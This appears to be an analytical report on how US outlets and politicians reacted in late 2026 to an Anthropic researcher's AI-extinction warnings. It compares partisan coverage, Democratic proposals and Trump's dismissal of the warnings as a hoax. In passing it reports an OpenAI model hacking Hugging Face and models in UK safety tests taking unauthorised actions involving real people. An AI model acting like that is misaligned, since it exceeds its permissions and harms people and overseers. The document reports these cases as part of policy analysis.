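Outlets of every leaning quoted the same sentence from Coxon's thread, about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade. Their treatment of it varied a good deal, and an outlet's politics were only a rough guide to its coverage. The comparison below uses selected articles, nearly all from September 2026, and omits some large right-wing sites, including Breitbart and the Daily Caller. It suggests the range of treatment but not how common each kind was.

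### News reports before and after Trump's reply

The first news reports differed little. The Washington Times (2026), a conservative daily, reported on 9 September that a researcher had warned of doomsday and that industry insiders agreed with him. Berrien's news report for the conservative Daily Wire, *AI Insiders Reveal The Nightmare Scenario Keeping Them Up At Night*, described researchers "blowing the whistle on their own companies". Berrien also cited two OpenAI safety researchers who wanted an immediate slowdown and an Anthropic employee who said there was no viable scientific plan for containing self-improving machines. He mentioned David Sacks's doubts about Anthropic's motives and Senator Ted Cruz's worry about losing the lead to China.

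On the left, Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduced the thread in full and called the workers' fears legitimate. It differed from the right-leaning reports mainly in assigning blame. It said that Trump and his allies in Congress had taken a hands-off approach while the industry spent heavily on lobbying and campaigns. Common Dreams' follow-up on 9 September, *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026), focused on Congress's inaction.

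On 14 September Trump called the warnings a hoax, and some partisan outlets then reported on him instead of the researchers. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* blamed him and Speaker Mike Johnson for playing down a serious danger. The New Republic's *Trump’s Angry Tirades on AI Accidentally Wreck GOP’s Midterm Strategy* reported mainly that he had hurt vulnerable Republicans who wanted to look concerned about AI.

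RedState, a conservative site, sided with the president. Its writer accused Democrats and the media of "AI fearmongering" before an election and repeated Trump's claim that such fears helped China. This argument was awkward because a Republican, John Kennedy, had written the AI bill that had just failed in the Senate. Neither RedState nor Truthout named any of the researchers, so their readers could follow the dispute between the parties without learning who had given the warnings or what their evidence was.

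### Suspicion of the companies on both sides

Outlets on both the left and the right suspected that AI companies talk about doom to make money. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* had pointed out that the companies issued their warnings while raising historic amounts of capital. After Coxon's resignation, the magazine's deputy editor, Jason Linkins, wrote in *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* that such warnings excite investors and that Anthropic's coming share sale made this a curious time to resign. But he gave Coxon the benefit of the doubt and asked for safety rules like those governing nuclear weapons.

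A commentary in The Daily Wire went much further and called the resignation "an op". The writer thought Coxon too junior and too new at Anthropic to be a whistleblower, and complained that the *Wall Street Journal* had not mentioned his short tenure until the tenth paragraph. Officers of three groups that campaign on AI risk had shared his post within fifteen minutes. All three had ties to money from Jaan Tallinn, a large investor in Anthropic. The writer inferred that Anthropic wanted to frighten the government into rules that would eliminate its competitors.

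The evidence for coordination is better than the evidence that Anthropic was behind it. In the Hindustan Times profile *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon said that he decided to leave on his own and then took advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his statements. This is slightly at odds with his denial on Fox News that he had coordinated with any third party. But it does not connect Anthropic to the plan, and he had accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of irresponsibility.

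The theory is also hard to test. The Daily Wire's writer thought Anthropic wanted regulation because it was falling behind OpenAI, whereas Karpf had distrusted its call for coordination because the company was winning. If Anthropic has the same motive whether it is ahead or behind, its position in the race is weak evidence of whether it is sincere.

Late in the month Reuters and the *Financial Times* obtained a leaked copy of Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company warned that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of real alarm, though it would also do little to sell shares.

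Axios and the Washington Post's editorial board, neither allied with a party, disagreed about the warnings. Axios reported that its journalists had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the labs, who sounded increasingly "spooked". The Post's board wrote that the warnings "merit a certain skepticism", in an editorial quoted by The Week. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, took no side. Its reporter wrote in *Poll* (2026) that voters in both parties feared AI could destroy humanity, but that their belief did not make it true.

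| Outlet | What is the news? | Researchers' motive | Who is to blame? | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Dreams (left) | A researcher quits over a danger his colleagues also fear | Sincere fear | Trump, Republicans in Congress, industry lobbying | Not mentioned |
| The New Republic (left) | The industry says its own product may kill everyone | Open to doubt before a share sale | AI companies and their political money | Would exploit a US ban |
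| Axios (centre) | Insiders are frightened by what they are building | Sincere | Competition between the labs | Should change how it reviews models, as should the US |
| Washington Post editorial, in The Week | The warnings deserve scepticism | Not discussed in the quoted passages | Nobody; Congress might overregulate | Not in the quoted passages |
| The Daily Wire commentary (right) | A campaign to manipulate the public | Profit and control of regulators | Anthropic, Democrats, a gullible press | Only in a quotation from a Democrat |
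| RedState (right) | Democrats stir up fear before the midterms | Researchers not discussed | Democrats and the media | Gains from American fear |
| The Blaze (right) | Both parties' voters share the fear | None suggested | Nobody | Not named |
| The American Conservative (right) | The danger calls for a political response | Worth questioning before a share sale | The White House and its allies | The White House's excuse for inaction |

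### Where leaning was a poor guide

The American Conservative broke most sharply with the president. Its mid-September essay granted that people should question a company about to sell shares, especially on technical matters most Americans cannot judge, but called it "sheer recklessness" to dismiss the warnings out of hand in 2026. The writer argued that conservatives distrust swift and radical change because they want to keep their values, institutions and way of life, and saw few developments that threaten more such change than AI. A reader who thought extinction fanciful could still accept this argument because of what AI might do to work, war and education.

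In the essay, the writer accused Trump's allies of choosing "beat China" as their rationale and effective altruism as a domestic villain. The writer predicted that by 2028 Republicans would probably be the party of AI and Democrats the party of its critics, after which rational discussion would end. As evidence that this had not happened yet, the writer cited sceptics on the right such as Steve Bannon, Tucker Carlson, Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis.

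A columnist in PJ Media's *Tech Leaders and Economists Push Back Against AI Alarmism*, published on 2 October 2026, had reluctantly concluded that a slowdown or even a pause might be necessary. The columnist praised Amodei as a responsible leader and called Bernie Sanders the "Luddite-in-Chief". The columnist wanted companies to restrain themselves so that Congress would not do it for them.

Columnists at the same newspaper also disagreed. On 11 September, the Los Angeles Times column *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) accepted the warning and compared the companies' plans to driving a race car blindfolded. The paper's 30 September column, the source of the prospectus story, said that AI was not about to wipe out humanity and that such talk distracted from job losses and the environmental damage of data centres. Both columnists held the companies responsible, though for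 different dangers.

Fox News' media column *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) asked why the labs did not simply stop. So did a US editorial hostile to Trump, reprinted as The Korea Times' *America needs responsible leadership on AI development. It has Trump instead* (2026), though the two pieces had little else in common. Coxon had already answered this for Anthropic in his thread, where he said people at the company trusted nobody else to act responsibly. The editorial also wrongly attributed Hubinger's figure of more than 10% to Coxon, which made it seem that Coxon had given both the probability and the end-of-decade deadline.

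Views on China did not split neatly between left and right either. Linkins, on the left, thought Beijing would treat an American ban as a competitive opportunity, and Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) warned that slowing American companies could give China an advantage. Talking Points Memo's *Inside a Perfect Storm*, also on the left, however, concluded from the same rivalry that any agreement to slow down would have to include China.

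### Do the builders of AI know best?

The Post's editorial board argued that people who work closely with AI have no "special knowledge" of what future machines will become and cannot say how society will adapt. The board feared that the researchers' warnings would push Congress into overregulating a promising technology. The Week pointed out that Jeff Bezos, who owns the Post, co-founded an AI lab in 2025. That is a reason to look for self-interest among the sceptics too, though it does not show that their argument is wrong.

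The Daily Wire's commentary included an example that fits the second objection well. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete within about five years. According to a post reproduced in the commentary, machines did become very good at reading scans, but hospitals did more scans as they became cheaper, and Hinton admitted that he had not really understood the job. His mistake was mostly about what people would do with the technology. A forecast of extinction also depends on what people do, including whether they notice a dangerous system and can stop it.

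Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, said in the Los Angeles Times column of 30 September that predictions of extinction look like quantitative forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies", because every one depends on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues had examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as ways AI might kill everyone. They found that all three required human action and that the attacker would have to overcome significant constraints, but they still said extinction threats "cannot be ruled out".

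Other critics blamed journalists for choosing the wrong experts. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in the British magazine Prospect, criticised reporters for assuming that the people who make a technology must understand it best. It cited the linguist Emily Bender, who objected that the press believed insiders, whether enthusiastic or terrified, and either ignored outside critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

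Some sceptics doubted that the labs could build the machines. A business column, Hindustan Times' *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, argued that models trained on text lack the tacit knowledge people use in the physical world. One of OpenAI's models had drawn a jet engine for a user but had not built one or staffed the factory. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denied that Anthropic or OpenAI could create superintelligence. He had suggested the day before that Congress might need to step in, so people who doubted the researchers' forecast did not always oppose regulation.

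Axios replied in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the researchers do know something the public does not, because the labs work with new models weeks before release and see early training data on future ones months in advance. This access gives them a real advantage in judging how fast AI is improving, but only a small one in predicting what will happen by 2030 or 2036. Axios also conceded that outsiders could not validate the warnings.

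In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander based his case on the trend in AI progress rather than on inside information. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that such systems will at some point surpass people. The psychologist Steven Pinker had objected that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that Pinker had doubted further progress at each stage since about GPT-2. That record is a reason to expect more capable machines, but it doesn't show whether people could control them.

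Researchers outside Anthropic also gave the warnings some support. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance gradually and be made safe, now saw a meaningful risk of losing control of it very soon. His change of mind is more informative than another warning from someone who was always worried, although he announced it while joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. But The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), a reprinted October editorial, cited three surveys of the field, including the International AI Safety Report, to show that experts had reached no consensus on extinction. Such disagreement is a good reason to distrust any particular percentage, but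 it does not mean the risk is small.

Lab researchers have their best claim to authority when they describe the present state of their own work, as Hubinger did when he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety admitting that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and that there was no known way to make them safe. An engineer could base such odds on tests and crash records. Hubinger had no such evidence for superintelligence, but his admission that Anthropic lacked a plan does not depend on the odds.

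The Post's board and The American Conservative's essayist both concluded that uncertainty called for humility. The board wanted patience before regulating a technology whose future nobody knew, while the essayist wanted to restrain the companies building it.

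## How Democrats took up the warnings

Before the warnings came, Democrats already wanted most of what they would demand in September 2026. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Senate Democrats, and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), defines superintelligence broadly enough to include a system that only matches people across a wide range of tasks.

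Other Democrats had asked for less. On 3 August Mark Kelly of Arizona and four other Democratic senators called for a law on how the government evaluates frontier models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They argued mainly on grounds of competitiveness, fearing that the administration's case-by-case restrictions on access to American models would drive customers to Chinese ones. A week later Casar and his colleagues asked Speaker Mike Johnson to have the heads of the largest AI companies testify "under oath" about the summer's security incidents, according to The Next Web. Ted Lieu of California, one of the few politicians to sign the 2023 extinction statement, already had a kill switch bill with a Republican co-sponsor.

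Democrats had also been arguing with one another. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, set up a party commission, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, with Lieu, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey as co-chairs. In June 2026 the three rejected a draft bill that another Democrat, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, had written with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment", which suggests that they thought it too weak.

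### What party leaders asked for

Rank-and-file Democrats took up Coxon's post immediately. Lieu called it "Exhibit number 739" in favour of his bill. Party leaders were slower to respond, and on 11 September Solender found little apparent urgency among them.

Barack Obama spoke about AI at a fundraiser with Jeffries on Thursday 10 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* reported that he urged Democrats to prepare "a framework for a very public conversation" and wanted AI at the centre of the party's agenda in Congress and before the 2028 presidential primary. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* described him as wanting a clear message before the midterms. Obama said AI could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it" and beneficial if we do, a much milder warning than the researchers had given.

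Hillary Clinton was more alarmed than Obama. The next morning she said on television that AI was becoming "too dangerous" to let partisanship paralyse Washington. She proposed an AI commission "on warp speed", a reference to the COVID-19 vaccine programme, which she called the one good thing Trump did in his first term. She also wanted the government to enlist China. She paraphrased the heads of the AI companies as pleading, "Stop us before something really bad happens." Neither she nor Obama proposed a particular rule.

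Jeffries told ABC on Sunday 13 September that he wanted action "so that we can slow down, as the CEOs have recently acknowledged" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei had published his essay the day before, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with it. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, called the industry leaders' statements "a bright flashing red light" the same Sunday. The executives probably made it easier for cautious Democrats to endorse a slowdown, because the idea was harder to call anti-business once three of the largest AI companies had accepted it.

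On Monday Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing on AI for all senators. "If Trump does not act, Congress must," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He wanted officials to explain how they tested frontier models before release, how they kept advanced chips from China, and how they would defend hospitals, water systems and power grids against cyberattacks that used AI. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) noted that he had proposed no legislation. Schumer had convened nine forums on AI in 2023 and helped write a policy roadmap. His request did not address extinction, so a senator who dismissed Coxon's claims could still want the briefing.

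Schumer complained that the administration had not published the voluntary framework for evaluating models that it drew up in the summer. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still asking for it in October. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted to go further and make testing compulsory. He said the country should "pump the brakes" until it had rules.

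### From extinction to oligarchs, jobs and data centres

Coxon had described a race in which each company feared what its rivals would do, but Sanders put more of the blame on the companies' owners. At a Washington forum on 15 September, where Steve Bannon also spoke, he said that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made virtually all the decisions about AI, and that their chief goal was more wealth and power, according to Common Dreams.

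The researchers' warnings fitted easily into what Sanders had been saying for months. When he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres in March, they said it would "ensure the safety of humanity", and he warned against leaving the future to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The September announcement of a bill to ban artificial superintelligence promised to "stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

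The best remedy depends on which account is right. If companies race because they fear one another, an agreement to slow down together, as Amodei proposed, might be enough. If their owners mainly want money and power, a voluntary agreement would do little. Sanders used the executives' own words to argue for compulsion. In remarks that Common Dreams published, he said they "publicly acknowledge that they do not fully understand the technology", so it was irresponsible to let them make it more advanced.

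Casar also raised job losses. He wrote in his August letter to Johnson that advanced AI was "a clear risk to the safety and security of the American people" and that AI "threatens to displace millions of American workers" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026)). Pramila Jayapal of Washington, who co-chairs a House caucus against monopolies, raised data centres at a hearing on surveillance. She said communities had been organising against them for months and that "now top researchers and even CEOs" were warning of "the extinction of humanity". She proposed a federal charter for AI companies like the one that banks have (News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*). A charter might restrain a monopoly, but she did not explain how it would keep a superintelligence under control.

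Van Hollen said that political corruption had "enabled" the AI threat, and that technology investors had backed Trump under "an implicit deal" that gave them a free hand on AI policy. He may be right about what the donors wanted, but the industry also gave money to Democrats, including members of Jeffries's commission.

Combining the warnings with these other complaints lets a politician use one speech to reach both people who fear extinction and the many who doubt it but dislike data centres or worry about their jobs. But attacking Trump's donors in the same speech may put off Republicans who share the fear of extinction.

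Several Democrats blamed Republicans. Joe Morelle of New York told Solender that they "should be ashamed that they did absolutely nothing the last four years". Greg Landsman of Ohio said that everyone, "including the industry", wanted regulation and that Johnson did not care. Republicans had controlled the House since January 2023, but Democrats had held the Senate and the White House for half of that time, and the Senate passed no AI safety law either. Sanders, by contrast, said that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties.

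Landsman was also too generous to the industry. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law, was astonished that OpenAI's lobbyists claimed to support "all the bills they lobbied against".

### The letter to Speaker Johnson

The Democrats' most concrete demand that week was that Mike Johnson bring House members back immediately. Solender (2026), in *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*, reported on 11 September that Sam Liccardo was circulating a letter making this request. The House had one more week of work before it left to campaign, and its leaders had already cancelled two weeks scheduled for late September. Liccardo represents part of Silicon Valley and succeeded Anna Eshoo, one of the Democrats who opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024.

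The letter asked the House to stay in session until Congress advanced "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards". It warned of "catastrophic risk", and NBC Palm Springs' *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Cancel Recess Over AI Safety Concerns* (2026) listed large cybersecurity breaches and the use of AI to develop biological or chemical weapons as examples. The letter ended by imagining children who had read "a post-apocalyptic history, 'Why Congress Slept'", probably written by AI. Even this passage stops short of human extinction, since the children are alive to read the history. The title echoes *Why England Slept*, John F. Kennedy's 1940 book about Britain's failure to prepare for war.

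The letter used "bipartisan" to describe the safeguards, and some of the bills it recommended had Republican sponsors, but no Republican signed it. Liccardo wrote it, and George Whitesides, Trahan and Lieu were the first to join him. The final version of 16 September had 107 signatories, all House Democrats, according to a Liccardo press release carried by Targeted News Service. That was about half of the party's members in the House. Lieu had rejected Trahan's draft in June but was now asking the House to consider a later bill by Trahan and Obernolte.

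Another letter, released the same day, had bipartisan support. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led it, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* lists its ten signatories. Seven were Democrats, including Trahan, Lieu and Foushee, and three were Republicans: Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. They wrote to Jeffries as well as Johnson, urging action "as soon as practicable". They based their case on incidents that the companies had disclosed, and complained that OpenAI had taken about a week to notice that its model had hacked Hugging Face. Republicans could sign this more easily than a letter accusing a House led by their own Speaker of failing to act on a catastrophic threat.

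Johnson declined to cancel the recess and sent members home on 16 September, a day early. Jeffries then listed what Republicans had failed to do about groceries, health care, petrol prices, deportations and the war in Iran, but the remarks quoted in Shutt's *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability* do not mention AI. He and other party leaders held an event on AI the next day, where his deputy, Katherine Clark, said AI was "not a Republican or Democratic issue" (Stan 2026, *Action, not vacation*). Liccardo had accused Johnson of "shutting down Congress for seven weeks". It was hard for Democrats to seek Republican votes for a bill while campaigning for Republican seats.

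### The select committee and the doubters

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona senator, thought that Congress was badly organised for the problem. "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping," he said on CNN on 13 September, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva as *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*. He complained that an ordinary committee might take three years to produce a framework. Four days earlier he had asked Schumer and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, for a bipartisan select committee that could deal with AI as a whole instead of dividing it among the existing committees. The select committee would not have begun work until the next Congress, in January 2027, which was too late for the urgent problem he described, so he also suggested a summit with "the smartest people in the room".

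Lieu had privately pitched a similar panel to House Democratic leaders. Solender reported that Jeffries had not decided whether to create one if his party won, and that some members disliked the idea because it could take work from their own committees. But most of Solender's sources thought the panel had wide support and a decent chance of being created.

One supporter of a select committee on AI did not believe the warnings. A ranking member, the senior Democrat on a House committee, told Solender anonymously that Coxon was "wrong" and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. This lawmaker agreed that Congress needed a better grip on AI but thought it "would be a waste" for committee staff to study it at length when a select committee could "do that work for me". Gallego, by contrast, supported the proposal as a response to an emergency. Ranking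 members usually become chairs when their party wins the House, so the ranking member may have real power over AI bills in 2027.

The ranking member's rule of thumb has some merit, because members of Congress hear many alarming forecasts from people who want something, and they have little time to check them. But the rule is about the person making the forecast, so it would also lead a legislator to ignore an extreme prediction that happened to be right. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico was more careful on 24 September, when he also asked Thune and Schumer for a select committee. He wrote that the warnings deserved "full attention and serious examination", but that Congress should not assume that every prediction would come true. Some of his evidence does not depend on Coxon's credibility. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reports that Luján relied partly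 on documented cases, including tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which models took unauthorised actions involving real people.

Critics on the left doubted the party leaders. On ABC, Jeffries had cited his AI commission as proof that Democrats were preparing "an aggressive framework". Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* examined the campaign funding of the commission's members. Gottheimer had the endorsement of Leading the Future, a political fund whose largest donors include OpenAI's president. Public First Action, which got most of its money from Anthropic, had spent $1.6 million helping Foushee survive a primary against a progressive. Zoe Lofgren, who had opposed SB 1047 partly because she thought it focused too much on extreme risks, had received donations from a prominent technology investor. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door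 Project, a watchdog group, called the members "the favorite Democrats of tech oligarchs".

The donations are a fair reason for suspicion, but the donors did not all want the same thing. Public First Action, which supported Bores for his safety law, and Leading the Future, which tried to defeat him, had spent millions against each other. The commission's co-chairs had also turned down Trahan's draft three months before the warnings, apparently because it did too little. Truthout's better point is that both companies want many more data centres, which progressives oppose. A Democrat who took money from either side might support safety tests but still disappoint Sanders on data centres.

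### November and December

Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will be able to issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects what members say they will investigate. The newest entries on 1 December concerned Google's dealings with schools, Nvidia chips in China and the Department of Homeland Security's use of surveillance technology. Casar and Jayapal, who had both cited the dangers of advanced AI in the summer and autumn, led the letters about Google.

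Sanders raised extinction again the next day in a speech on the Senate floor. He called AI "a national emergency" and said his greatest worry was what it might do to humanity. He told senators that he was not an expert but listened to people who were, and he quoted Evan Hubinger's September reply to Coxon, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. He also cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction within a few decades, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

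Much of Sanders's speech was about other issues, including lost jobs, privacy, children and democracy. He said that 46 of 47 communities that voted on data centres had chosen to restrict or suspend them. He also said that recent failures in air travel, banking and email could be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns". This claim was poorly supported, since the Associated Press had reported in November that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

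Sanders made a stronger argument when he admitted that he might be mistaken. "Maybe my critics are right," he said, but "I would rather be safe than sorry." This argument holds even if disaster is unlikely, provided that the probability is not negligible and that a pause would give up little compared with the risk. His opponents deny the second condition when they talk about China or about the medicines AI might discover. His reply was weaker when, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he said that people who called him an alarmist were asking the public to trust "the multibillionaires who own the major AI companies". That did not describe all of his critics, since the ranking member who thought Coxon was wrong had not asked anyone to trust Altman.

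Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January. The Democratic Party has not adopted it, although in September Abdul El-Sayed, its Senate candidate in Michigan, backed the pause. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus about what a bill should contain. Members were discussing federal safety standards, continuous outside evaluation, compulsory incident reports and kill switches, and had not settled whether federal rules should override state ones.

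Lawmakers had also not yet decided whether to create a Senate select committee, AP reported. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party, went further in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, arguing for a joint committee of both chambers because the automation of AI research was too urgent to wait. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats might do better to align their proposals with a White House framework from March, which covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. Trump could sign a bill on those subjects without conceding anything to Coxon.

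## How President Trump and his allies rejected the warnings

President Trump rejected the warnings while Democratic leaders were still deciding what to ask for. On Sunday 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown, reporters asked Trump about it at a golf course in Ireland. He answered that the US was leading China and that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Savage Minds' *The Blind Leading the Sighted*. He also said one could think about some kind of safeguards, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Трамп отверг замедление развития ИИ из-за угрозы уничтожения человечества*.

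Trump conceded much less on Monday, when he published six posts on the subject, according to the AFP report in Gulf News, *‘I am the hoax buster’*. He also telephoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, during an interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that he assured the audience over the speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Trump had now played down the need for new safety checks on four consecutive days, according to a CNN passage reproduced in The UnPopulist's *Trump’s AI Plan* (2026).

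Over the following days Trump and his allies gave several reasons for dismissing the warnings. Some of these reasons contradict one another.

### The claim that the danger is a hoax

Trump wrote on Monday that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax, no different from the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links with Russia or his two impeachments. In another post he called the fear of AI "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*. He wrote that the people who expected AI to destroy the world and thought data centres were bad for their neighbourhoods had earlier said climate change would end the world. He called them revolutionaries for "a Bad and Evil Cause" and promised the public would soon find out who they were working for.

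Bernie Sanders had also talked about extinction and data centres together, which helped him reach more people. Doing so was riskier for Trump, because he was telling voters who merely disliked a nearby data centre that they had fallen for a hoax. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* cited an August survey in which 75% of the public opposed data centres in their communities.

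A hoax is a deliberate deception, and Trump gave no evidence of one. The Savage Minds essayist complained that Trump had cited no assessment by any agency of his own government. Trump claimed that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to hinder AI, but he did not say where Xi had announced it, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. The researchers may be wrong, but there are good reasons to think they believe what they say. Jacob Coxon lost his Anthropic shares by resigning when he did, and Evan Hubinger said under his own name that his employer had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Sceptics such as Michael Vermeer of RAND took a much more defensible position than Trump's, doubting the forecasts without accusing anyone of lying.

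Some of Trump's comparisons also fit better than others. The Russia investigation and the impeachments concerned things that people had allegedly already done, so investigators could look for evidence. Climate change is a closer match, because there too scientists made a forecast and asked for costly action. In a later September post, Trump wrote that the same people had once said everyone would be dead in twelve years because of global warming. Vesti.bg's *Тръмп*, which published the post in Bulgarian, traced the number to a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel. The panel had said that emissions needed to fall by about half by 2030 for the world to have a chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees, but it had not predicted that everyone would die.

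Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made a similar mistake about the AI researchers when he tried to explain Trump's word to reporters on Tuesday. He said the president meant that the media and social media get "spun up" about a catastrophe and everybody starts predicting death within a decade. "You're not all going to be dead in 10 years," he said, according to Truthout. None of the researchers had said that everyone would die, only that everyone could. Johnson's claim is probably true, but it doesn't settle whether a risk as high as Hubinger's estimate of more than one in ten would be worth acting on. It is also narrower than what Trump wrote, since Trump gave no deadline and also dismissed "all other things bad."

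Johnson treated at least part of the subject as real. On Sunday he had said that he wanted to summon the companies' executives to "one big meeting". He said the executives disagreed about what the guardrails should be but knew more about the technology than Congress did. He opposed an emergency moratorium because he thought it would let China win the race.

Trump also accepted that AI companies could do harm. He wrote that his administration had already stopped AI "people" such as Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad, 'things'", and that it had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them, according to the Los Angeles Times. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. At the Los Angeles conference, he said he was genetically suited to understanding the issue because his uncle had taught at MIT. A writer for The UnPopulist accepted that people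 could reasonably disagree about how much to regulate AI, but objected to leaving the decision to one man. Criminal law also mostly punishes people after the harm has happened, and the researchers were worried about harm that nobody could undo.

### The charge that the companies want protection from rivals

Vice President Vance repeated the rent-seeking charge he had made in Paris in February 2025 on the day of Trump's posts. He told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier labs "begging the government to regulate them" and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*.

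In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, described "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to "lock us into market dominance". Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, people asked him all the time to regulate them, and that they meant "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell.

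Basu reported that David Sacks and the co-hosts of his podcast called the alarm a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, and linked it to the election and to the growing threat from open-source AI, which competes with the products the labs sell. Their concern was roughly that regulation can protect large companies, which it can do in several ways. A safety audit or a licence may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, but the small company has less revenue to pay for it. A limit on how fast anyone may improve a model would help whichever company was ahead when the limit took effect. Rules that require developers to supervise their models or switch them off are hardest on those who give their models away, because they lose control of each copy once somebody downloads it.

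Several of the proposals do fit Cruz's complaint that regulation would favour large companies. The licensing agency Sam Altman proposed in 2023 would have given established companies an advantage, and Amodei proposed limits on the pace of progress while Anthropic was ahead. But OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 does not fit the complaint. Whether a rule favours large companies depends on how legislators write it, so the complaint is a better argument for exempting small developers, as SB 1047 did, than for having no rules.

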